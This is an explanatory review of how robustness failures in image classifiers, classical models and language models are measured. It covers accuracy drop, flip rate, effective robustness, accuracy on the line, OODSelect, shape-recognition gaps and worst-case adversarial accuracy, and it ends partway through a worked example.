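# Large-scale measurement of robustness failures in neural networks, classical models and commercial language systems

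## What counts as a robustness failure and how it is scored

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer. Its developers usually test it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers that they kept out of training, and report its clean accuracy, the share of these unaltered inputs that it answers correctly. High clean accuracy shows that the model does well on inputs that resemble the training examples. A foggy photograph, a question with a typo or a patient from another hospital may not resemble them. A robustness failure is an error that appears when the input or its source changes in a way the system should be able to handle.

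In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies of medical prediction models and found eight concepts of robustness, including tolerance of missing values and of mislabelled training data. Studies that count failures in finished models deal mainly with three of these concepts: robustness to accidental changes to the input, to adversarial attacks, and to data from a new population or setting.

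### Systems and sources of failure

An image classifier is typically a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan". Hospitals often score patients with a classical model, meaning a supervised model that is not a deep neural network. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability of dying in hospital. A tree ensemble calculates its probability by combining many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the same values. A chatbot reached over the internet is a large language model on a company's servers. Outsiders can test it only through a query-only audit, in which they send text and read the replies without seeing the model.

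Testers have more to alter in a chatbot's input. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a prompt contains a task description and often worked examples as well as the data, so its wording and length matter along with any noise. They also warn that the training data is so large that it may have included the test questions.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same. The simplest way to choose one is at random from a list. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five severities each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition collection. An adversary instead searches for whichever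 small change makes one particular model fail. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is later used on. It can arise without anyone designing it, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients get older.

Hendrycks and Dietterich express the contrast between random and adversarial testing as two formulas. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Robustness to corruptions is the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the minimum, over all small distortions δ, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y. An average over random draws can easily miss a damaging change that a search would find. A successful search proves that a damaging change exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

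*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, explains the one proven link between the two: moving a network's nearest error further away also increases its tolerance of random noise. This link does not extend to natural distribution shift, because attacks measure the size of a change by a mathematical distance that does not correspond to the changes that occur in the world. Testing for natural shift requires collecting new data. Labels in the literature do not reliably separate these categories. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), for example, classes both corruptions and adversarial examples as "synthetic distribution shifts".

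The tests are also spread unevenly across types of system. Among the healthcare studies that Balendran and colleagues reviewed, only those on deep learning tested adversarial attacks. None attacked a logistic regression or a tree ensemble, so these studies don't show whether those models would withstand an attack.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and worst-case accuracy

Shifted accuracy is the share of correct answers on the perturbed inputs or the new data. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose output changes under perturbation, whether or not either output is correct. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly under every allowed perturbation.

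Suppose a chatbot labels ten messages to a clinic as urgent, routine, prescription or administrative. A tester sends each message as written and then in three variants, one with a typo, one reworded and one with extra spaces.

| Message | As written | Typo | Reworded | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 and 6 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 7 | right | right | wrong | right |
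| 8 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | same wrong answer | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | different wrong answer | right | right |
| Correct | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Clean accuracy is 80%. Shifted accuracy is 24 out of 30, also 80%, so the accuracy drop is zero. This is because typos lower accuracy by 20 points and the other two edits each raise it by 10. But the output differs from the original in 9 of the 30 comparisons, a flip rate of 30%, and only messages 1 to 4 are right every time, so worst-case accuracy is 40%. The accuracy drop is useful to a manager who wants to know how many messages will be misrouted in total, but it doesn't measure how often an edit such as a stray space sends a patient's message to a different queue.

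Real models can change many answers with a much smaller net change in accuracy. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, which describes a software tool for altering text, previews a result on multiple-choice science questions. Swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" changed around fifty answers on each model but left net accuracy almost unchanged. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, gave four small language models 300 health items, first unaltered and then preceded by a false health claim that was labelled as unsupported. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, while their accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points respectively.

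Each measure has its traps. A model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has a perfect flip rate of zero. The flip rate also depends on the unit of counting: in the clinic example 30% of comparisons show a change, but 60% of messages change at least once. Worst-case accuracy can only fall as a tester adds variants, so 40% after three variants and 40% after three hundred describe very different models. (Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, is a similarly strict standard for repeated attempts.)

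Names and formulas also vary. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip probability" for the flip rate defined above, and "flip rate" for that number divided by the result for AlexNet, an early neural network. Their formula for adversarial robustness, read literally, scores a model on the single distortion that does the most harm across all images. For the clinic messages, that distortion would be typos and the score would be 60%, whereas counting message by message gives 40%.

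Under distribution shift, researchers can usually measure only a drop in accuracy. New patients, for example, are not altered copies of old ones, so there are no pairs of outputs to compare. Accuracy may also drop because the new cases are harder. Effective robustness is one attempt to account for this. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy achieve on that data.

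### When a perturbation is valid

A changed output counts as a robustness failure only if the edit left the right answer unchanged. In *Brittlebench*, a large test of language models on altered prompts, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat an edit as valid if it preserves the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit type. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

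Other checks are much less reassuring, partly because they use a different criterion. Tran used a language model to classify whether altered text kept its meaning. It classified every formatting change as preserving meaning, but only 74% of word-level edits. Dropping a word can change a message's meaning without changing the answer to a multiple-choice question. The 74% figure is rough because Tran's check used only six source texts.

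The strength of the edit matters too, because a wrong answer is weak evidence against a model if the edit destroyed information needed to answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, rewrote prompts to imitate non-native English and then added typos. Two raters compared 288 of the edited prompts, spread over three typo rates, with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its meaning and its key information. Liu and colleagues warn that heavier typos can destroy information the task depends on, and they treat the highest rate as a severe stress test, well beyond everyday typing.

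Adversarial search adds another problem, because changing a text's meaning is a reliable way to change a model's answer. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of films and services in which nine automatic attacks had replaced words. Readers gave the altered reviews their original label, positive or negative, 71.9% of the time, compared with 88.8% for unaltered reviews. Since readers and official labels disagree fairly often even without an attack, the fair measure of the damage is the 17-point gap. The damage varied widely between attacks: readers matched the label only 55.4% of the time under two of them, not far above chance, and 87.5% under another.

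Human checking is slow, so many researchers now use a language model instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that people had already judged. When choosing between the two sentences in each English pair, three commercial models detected between 9% and 20% of the pairs whose official label at least half the human judges had rejected. A single human judge detected 47%. The false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that are harder for language models. Across an English and a French collection, ten open language models scored 18.9 points lower on pairs that people accepted but the main automatic filter flagged than on pairs it passed. Deleting everything flagged raised those models' accuracy by 5.6 points. The study used grammar tests, not perturbed prompts, but a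 filter with the same bias in a robustness test would remove variants on which models fail and people do not, and the measured drop in performance would be too small.

Validity is also different from realism. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, found that only 11 of 33 studies relied on inputs a clinician might plausibly produce. Most of the others used deliberately deceptive prompts, which can be a valid test of attacks but a poor guide to performance in routine care. One study altered the patient's basic attributes, which puts the test's validity in doubt because the best treatment can depend on age or sex. Tables of patient data raise a related problem. The same small increase in a recorded blood pressure could be an error, which leaves the patient's risk unchanged, or a real rise, which may change it.

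### How many inputs a test needs

A single chatbot error on a question with a typo doesn't show how often such errors occur, or whether the model would have failed on the clean question too. Testing each input in both clean and corrupted form shows whether the model fails only on the corrupted one, and testing thousands of inputs gives a failure rate with an error bar. Results from several models help distinguish a general weakness from a problem with one product. Testing under further conditions, such as the five severities of ImageNet-C, shows how quickly accuracy falls as the corruption gets worse.

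Small drops need surprisingly large tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions n. For a test that catches a real drop of size d four times out of five, and raises a false alarm one time in twenty, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where V is the variance of the difference in score. Take a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, so that d = 0.02. If the tester uses one set of questions for the clean condition and a fresh set for the perturbed one, the two variances add up: V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.33. The formula then requires about 6,500 questions in each set, or 13,000 answers.

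The tester can instead put the same questions in both forms. Most questions are answered correctly both times or incorrectly both times, and these contribute nothing to the difference. If the perturbation changes 6% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, then V = 0.10 − 0.02² ≈ 0.10, and about 1,950 questions are enough, or 3,900 answers. Pairing reduces the number needed because it cancels out differences in question difficulty, which would otherwise obscure a two-point effect. The reduction is smaller when the model is erratic. If 11% of answers change from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, detecting the same two-point drop takes about 3,900 questions.

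For Zhao and Yang's 300 health items, the separate confidence intervals for original and altered prompts overlap for three of the four models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and Qwen. Comparing the paired answers to each item can still reveal a real drop. With 19.5% of answers changing, the paired margin of error on the drop is at most about 5 points either way. GPT-4.1-Nano's 8-point loss is therefore clearly real and Qwen's 6-point loss only just, but 300 items are far too few to establish the 2-point gap between them.

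A chatbot may also answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so some flips would have happened without any perturbation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat the instability they measured as an upper limit on what the wording caused. Researchers can account for this randomness by running the unaltered prompts twice and counting the flips between those runs as a baseline, or by averaging several answers to each question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the smallest detectable gap between two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap is 11 points when their overall scores are compared as if they had faced different problems, 8 when the results are paired by problem, and between 2 and 4 when answers are also averaged.

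Adding questions helps more than adding variants of the same question. The ten clinic messages produced thirty perturbed answers, but three versions of one message tend to succeed or fail together, so a formula that treats them as thirty independent trials gives an error bar that is too narrow. Miller found that the error was understated threefold on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

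When a study compares many models, a few of the dozens of differences between them will look significant by luck. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics package for such tests, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

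## How 204 image classifiers fared on new photographs

By 2020 researchers had published many methods for making image classifiers more robust, and had tested most of them on photographs altered with noise, simulated fog or adversarial changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether the benefits carried over to unaltered photographs from new sources. They ran 204 existing ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions and a collection of results 100 times larger than any before it.

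Of the classifiers, 78 were standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet photographs with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 had some robustness treatment, such as training on distorted or adversarial images, and 30 were trained on far more data, in some cases a billion Instagram pictures. These counts add up to 194, not 204, so the breakdown is approximate.

### Seven tests on unaltered photographs

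Seven of the tests involve natural distribution shift. The best known is ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set whose makers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's. Two more test sets consist of single frames from videos. Two others use the same videos but score each classifier on whichever neighbouring frame it handles worst, so they measure worst-case accuracy under natural variation. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many labelled photographs and kept only those that ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong.

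Classifiers could lose accuracy on new photographs simply because the labels are wrong or the photographs are harder even for people. Taori and colleagues therefore chose collections whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. They also cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. An ideal classifier should therefore have no substantial gap between the two, yet all 78 standard models did worse on ImageNetV2.

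*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score, calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible labels. Shifted test sets contain more images with high scores, on which error rates are much higher, and this accounts for a large part of the accuracy drop. The finding is compatible with the human results because the score measures difficulty for models. For example, a ship in a dry dock might confuse a network that has learned to associate ships with the sea, but most people would recognize it easily.

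### Effective and relative robustness

In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Ranking the models by accuracy on the new photographs would put B first because it started out more accurate, even though it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. The researchers use effective robustness to correct for this difference in starting accuracy.

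To calculate it, they plot every standard model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. They convert both percentages to the logit scale,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages could hold only over a limited range. The logit scale has no such ceiling. They then fit a straight line through the standard models only:

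logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b.

Here x is clean accuracy and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with that clean accuracy achieves. The effective robustness of a model f, written ρ(f), is its height above this line after conversion back to percentages:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f).

In a made-up example, the line has a = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds of a right answer. For an ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 66.7% accuracy. At 90% clean accuracy, they fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or 81.8%. Model A scores 75% after the shift, 8.3 points better than an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy, while Model B scores 76%, which is 5.8 points worse.

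The accuracy drop alone is a poor basis for comparing models. On the invented line, a model that starts at 80% accuracy loses 13.3 points and one that starts at 90% loses 8.2, though both have an effective robustness of zero.

A method can raise effective robustness and still make a classifier less useful. For example, retraining the ordinary 80% model might lower its clean accuracy to 70% and its shifted accuracy from 66.7% to 60%. An ordinary 70% model would score 53.8% on the shifted photographs, so effective robustness rises to 6.2 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ, which is the model's shifted accuracy after treatment minus its shifted accuracy before. Here it is −6.7 points. For a treatment to be worthwhile, both measures have to be positive.

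### How little carried over

The line fits the standard models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, where its r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that it accounts for, rounds to 1.00. The r² is 0.95 for ObjectNet and one of the video sets, and 0.83 for the other video set. Most of the models with a robustness treatment lie on or near the same lines, so the treatments produced little improvement on natural photographs beyond what higher clean accuracy would have produced.

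Many of these treatments did work on the altered images they were designed for. Taori and colleagues compared the non-standard models' robustness on synthetic tests with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for average robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 for robustness to adversarial attacks. (A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for roughly 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences in robustness to new photographs. Some single corruptions, such as changed brightness or Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but models trained on images with those corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

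Adversarially trained models did show effective robustness to neighbouring video frames, averaging 6.7 points on one of the two worst-frame tests and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy so much. On the first test, models without adversarial training still got more of the worst frames right.

More training data was the only treatment that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million of Google's internal images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend implied a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the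 trend, so the amount of data alone can't explain the gains.

To test the effect of training set size directly, Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet photographs, and on 500, 250 or 125 of the categories. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More pictures from the same source therefore seem to improve accuracy on new photographs only as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicts. The experiment covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet, so a much larger collection might still increase effective robustness.

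The pessimistic overall result depends partly on the choice of shifts. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R, a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, which they did not count among their seven natural shifts. The best model with extra training data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. A combination of two methods that train on artificially altered images reached 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also had a positive relative robustness of 5.7 points. Training on artificially altered images can therefore help a great deal when the new images differ in style, although it did little for ordinary photographs from another source.

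### Why ImageNet-A behaves differently

When accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the line bends sharply upward at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy of 76%. Models below that point score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the same as random guessing among its 200 categories. Above it, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The line bends because the dataset's makers selected photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Weaker models tend to misclassify the same photographs, while accuracy on them rises quickly among better models.

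Taori and colleagues compare this with Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning about text whose makers filtered the questions against existing models. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%. A very low score on a filtered test can therefore reflect which models were used for filtering. Accuracy initially dropped less on ImageNetV2, but later models closed the gap much more slowly, so it is better evidence of a lasting weakness.

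### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the line through the standard models was peculiar to ImageNet or to modern neural networks, using more than 3,000 trained models and over 100,000 evaluations. They found that clean and shifted accuracy are related in the same way for many kinds of image data, a pattern now known by the paper's title. They used the probit scale, which is closely related to the logit, and measured how well each line fit.

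| Training data | New data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
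| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues also trained classical models on image data: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines (a family that includes the support vector machine). On CIFAR-10.2 these models lay on the same line as the neural networks, so they were as robust as networks would be at the same clean accuracy. Their accuracy can still drop by more points. Under the invented shift that halves the odds, a classical model with 50% clean accuracy would fall to 33%, a loss of 17 points, while a network at 90% would lose 8, and the difference would come entirely from their starting accuracy. These results cover only images, so tables of records, the usual material of classical models, need separate tests.

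Other changes to training also moved models along the line without shifting it. Miller and colleagues varied the size of the models and the settings of the learning algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. This is convenient for developers because the model with the best clean accuracy will usually be the best on new data too, though the drop in accuracy is no smaller.

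The pattern does not hold on every data set. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures weakened the relation, and it was barely visible on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from a hospital absent from the training data. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. A hospital could hardly have predicted from clean accuracy which of these models would work on its own slides.

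Later researchers found further exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested a more varied selection of models and found some real data sets on which higher clean accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced this inverse relation by colouring pictures of handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the digit, and mislabelling some of the training examples. Networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, showed the inverse relation when tested on digits whose colours were less informative. With correct labels, or when training stopped early, the usual positive relation returned.

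The exceptions matter because people use the line to make predictions. Baek and colleagues proposed estimating accuracy on new, unlabelled data from how often pairs of models agree, since agreement follows a line whenever accuracy does. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that both relations bend into a moon shape when the data contains misleading cues, and that the one for agreement lies above the one for accuracy. In that case, estimates based on agreement would tend to be too high.

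### Cues that the new data never reverses

A misleading cue, or spurious correlation, is a feature that helps a model on familiar data and hurts it elsewhere, such as the sea in photographs of ships. Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data. Some researchers took this as a sign that misleading cues do little harm in practice, because one might expect heavy reliance on them to make the most accurate models on familiar data do worst on new data.

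Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault, because many contain new data in which the cue still works. Suppose a classifier has to tell ships from cars, and the background gives the right answer for 95% of the training photographs. A model that uses only the background has 95% clean accuracy, while one that uses only the object's shape gets 85% on both familiar and new photographs. If the background still matches the object in 90% of the new photographs, the background model again scores higher, and accuracy appears to be on the line. If the background matches in only 20% of them, the background model scores 20%. The test exposes the shortcut only if the background matches the object in fewer than 85% of the new photographs.

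Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such cues, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they audited still show it, so they consider those sets unsuitable for measuring this kind of robustness. To find better tests, they suggest looking for events that naturally change the cues, such as a pandemic.

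They argue convincingly that there is a limit to what ImageNetV2 can show. Its makers tried to copy the original procedure, so whatever backgrounds went with an object in the old photographs probably still do in the new ones. This doesn't make the ImageNetV2 result wrong. The line still predicts how many errors to expect on new photographs of roughly the same kind, though it may not hold where the cues reverse.

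### How OODSelect finds hidden failures

Average accuracy can hide a reversal of the cues in some of the new data. Suppose that 70 of 100 new images resemble the training data and 30 do not. Model A classifies 63 of the 70 and 12 of the 30 correctly. Model B, which has lower clean accuracy, classifies 56 and 15 correctly. Model A has the higher overall accuracy, 75% to 71%, even though it does worse on the 30 unfamiliar images.

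In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built OODSelect, which searches for such groups without knowing in advance what the images have in common. They first train many models on the original data, up to 4,200 for one data set, and measure each model's clean accuracy. They then run every model on every new example and record a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size S on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with clean accuracy.

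Trying every subset would take far too long, since even a few thousand images allow an astronomical number of combinations. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

r + λ (S − Σ sⱼ)².

Here r is the correlation across models between clean accuracy (on the probit scale) and accuracy on the weighted examples. A strongly negative r means that models with higher clean accuracy tend to do worse on those examples. The other term is a penalty with strength λ that keeps the total weight close to S. By the end, most weights are near 0 or 1, so most examples are clearly either included or excluded.

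Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to seven test settings. They counted a relation as inverse if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
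| Everyday photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. For the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 over a selected subset of 1,000. The selected photographs include half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones include bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame, much like the training data.

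### Does searching guarantee finding something?

A search through so many combinations might turn up an inverse relation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the search is not guaranteed to succeed, and that a suitable subset may not exist if the data contains no misleading cues. They found one in every setting they tried, though for the sketches it covered only 6% of the images. Because finding a small subset means little, the useful evidence is a subset's size and how well it holds up under checks.

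Several checks suggest that the result is not due to chance. One group of models was used to choose each subset and a separate group to measure the correlation, so the result isn't tailored to particular models. When the two groups came from different families of network, the inverse correlation on the X-rays weakened but did not vanish. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect is not simply collecting hard images. Independently chosen subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

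These checks all reuse the images that the search selected because accurate models failed on them, even when the models tested are new. Mislabelled images could produce part of the pattern, because a better model more often gives the true answer, which is then marked wrong. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images suggests that label errors are not the whole explanation, but it can't rule them out for a small subset. A stronger test would be to describe the selected images in words, collect new images that fit the description, and check whether better models also do worse on those.

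Such descriptions are hard to write. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had the label "Pleural Other", a category for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. The difference is real but modest, and it would not let a radiologist recognise the risky images. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected photographs had in common, the models gave inconsistent answers. A correlation also measures only how regularly accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises, not how far it falls, so a drop of half a point can produce as strong a correlation as a drop of twenty points.

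The preprint says that accuracy on the line is "often" a product of pooling unlike examples, while the NeurIPS abstract says that it "can be", which fits the evidence better. None of the seven settings is ImageNetV2 or any other test from the 2020 study, so it is still unknown whether the almost perfect line there hides a large inverse subset. Still, the X-ray result is a good reason for a hospital not to rely on a pooled score.

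### Models trained on captioned web pictures

Many newer image systems, beginning with OpenAI's CLIP in 2021, learn from pictures and captions gathered from the web. CLIP learns to match each picture with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a toucan" and chooses the closest. It can do this without training on the labelled photographs that accompany the test, which is called zero-shot classification.

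Effective robustness is hard to interpret for a model trained on web data. The measure depends on one test set resembling the training data and the other not, but ImageNet may be unfamiliar to such a model. The shifted test images may also be familiar, because a large web collection may contain sketches, paintings and odd camera angles, or even the test pictures themselves. Researchers therefore disagree over how much of these models' success on shifted data is robustness and how much comes from training pictures that resemble the tests.

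Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, on the subsets that OODSelect had chosen. The inverse relation disappeared, and even the weakest correlations were clearly positive, at 0.62 for the everyday photographs, 0.78 for the sketches, 0.84 for the wildlife and 0.94 for the X-rays. They warn against reading this as robustness to misleading cues. The models were not explicitly trained on either the original data or the selected images, so both may have been equally new to them. Alternatively, both may have been in the training data, since many of these collections are public. Researchers can test which explanation is right by removing test-like pictures from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the scores.

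### Recognising objects by shape

Comparing models only with one another cannot reveal a weakness they all share, so researchers need people as a reference. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, people and five leading networks classified images that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. People named the object correctly by its shape in 87% of trials, and the networks in 35%. The tests differed in that the researchers told people to judge by shape or by texture, but read the networks' preferences from the probabilities they gave to each answer. However, the networks' correct answers by shape and by texture added up to only 61%, so the instruction can't explain the whole gap.

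Networks have similar trouble with broken outlines. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Some pictures showed only scattered fragments of the outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the vast majority of the networks failed as soon as the outline was broken up.

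In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. They tested people and more than 200 neural networks that varied widely in design and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, describes how they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate the cues viewers might use. Some versions were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a patch of texture, such as fur. A third type filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its overall shape.

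No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. People could still name the objects, so the networks' errors were robustness failures.

Miller and colleagues had found that very different models trained on the same pictures can perform almost identically after accounting for their accuracy, so the results are not 200 independent confirmations of a general weakness. The 240 pictures also include only five for each of the 48 categories, too few to say much about any single kind of object.

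The cause of the gap is less certain. According to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), the team's leading hypothesis is that networks learn to rely on texture because it predicts the label so well in large photograph collections. Texture would then be a misleading cue, like the sea behind a ship. Comparing networks that have already been trained can't confirm this. Confirming it would require training networks of identical design, some on ordinary photographs and others on pictures in which texture doesn't predict the label.

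## Worst-case tests on neural networks and classical models

In a worst-case test, the tester looks for the most harmful change that the rules allow, whereas the changes in photographs from a new source were not chosen to do harm. The tester fixes a set of allowed changes, searches it separately for each test input, and reports the share of inputs for which the search finds no error. An altered input that causes an error is called an adversarial example.

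### Robust accuracy on a two-pixel picture

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the allowed set as all valid inputs within a distance ε of the original. The most common distance, L∞, is the largest change to any single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance.

For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, robust accuracy is

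RA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy is worst-case accuracy over an infinite set of perturbations. The set includes leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy.

The worst-case change to a linear classifier's input can be calculated by hand. Suppose a classifier labels pictures of two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. It answers "day" if the score 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 is above zero and "night" otherwise. If each pixel can change by at most ε (an L∞ limit), the score falls most when both pixels darken by ε, which lowers it by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The smallest change that can flip the answer is therefore the absolute value of the score divided by 4. For any linear classifier, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

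| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | True label | Score | Smallest harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | day | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | day | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
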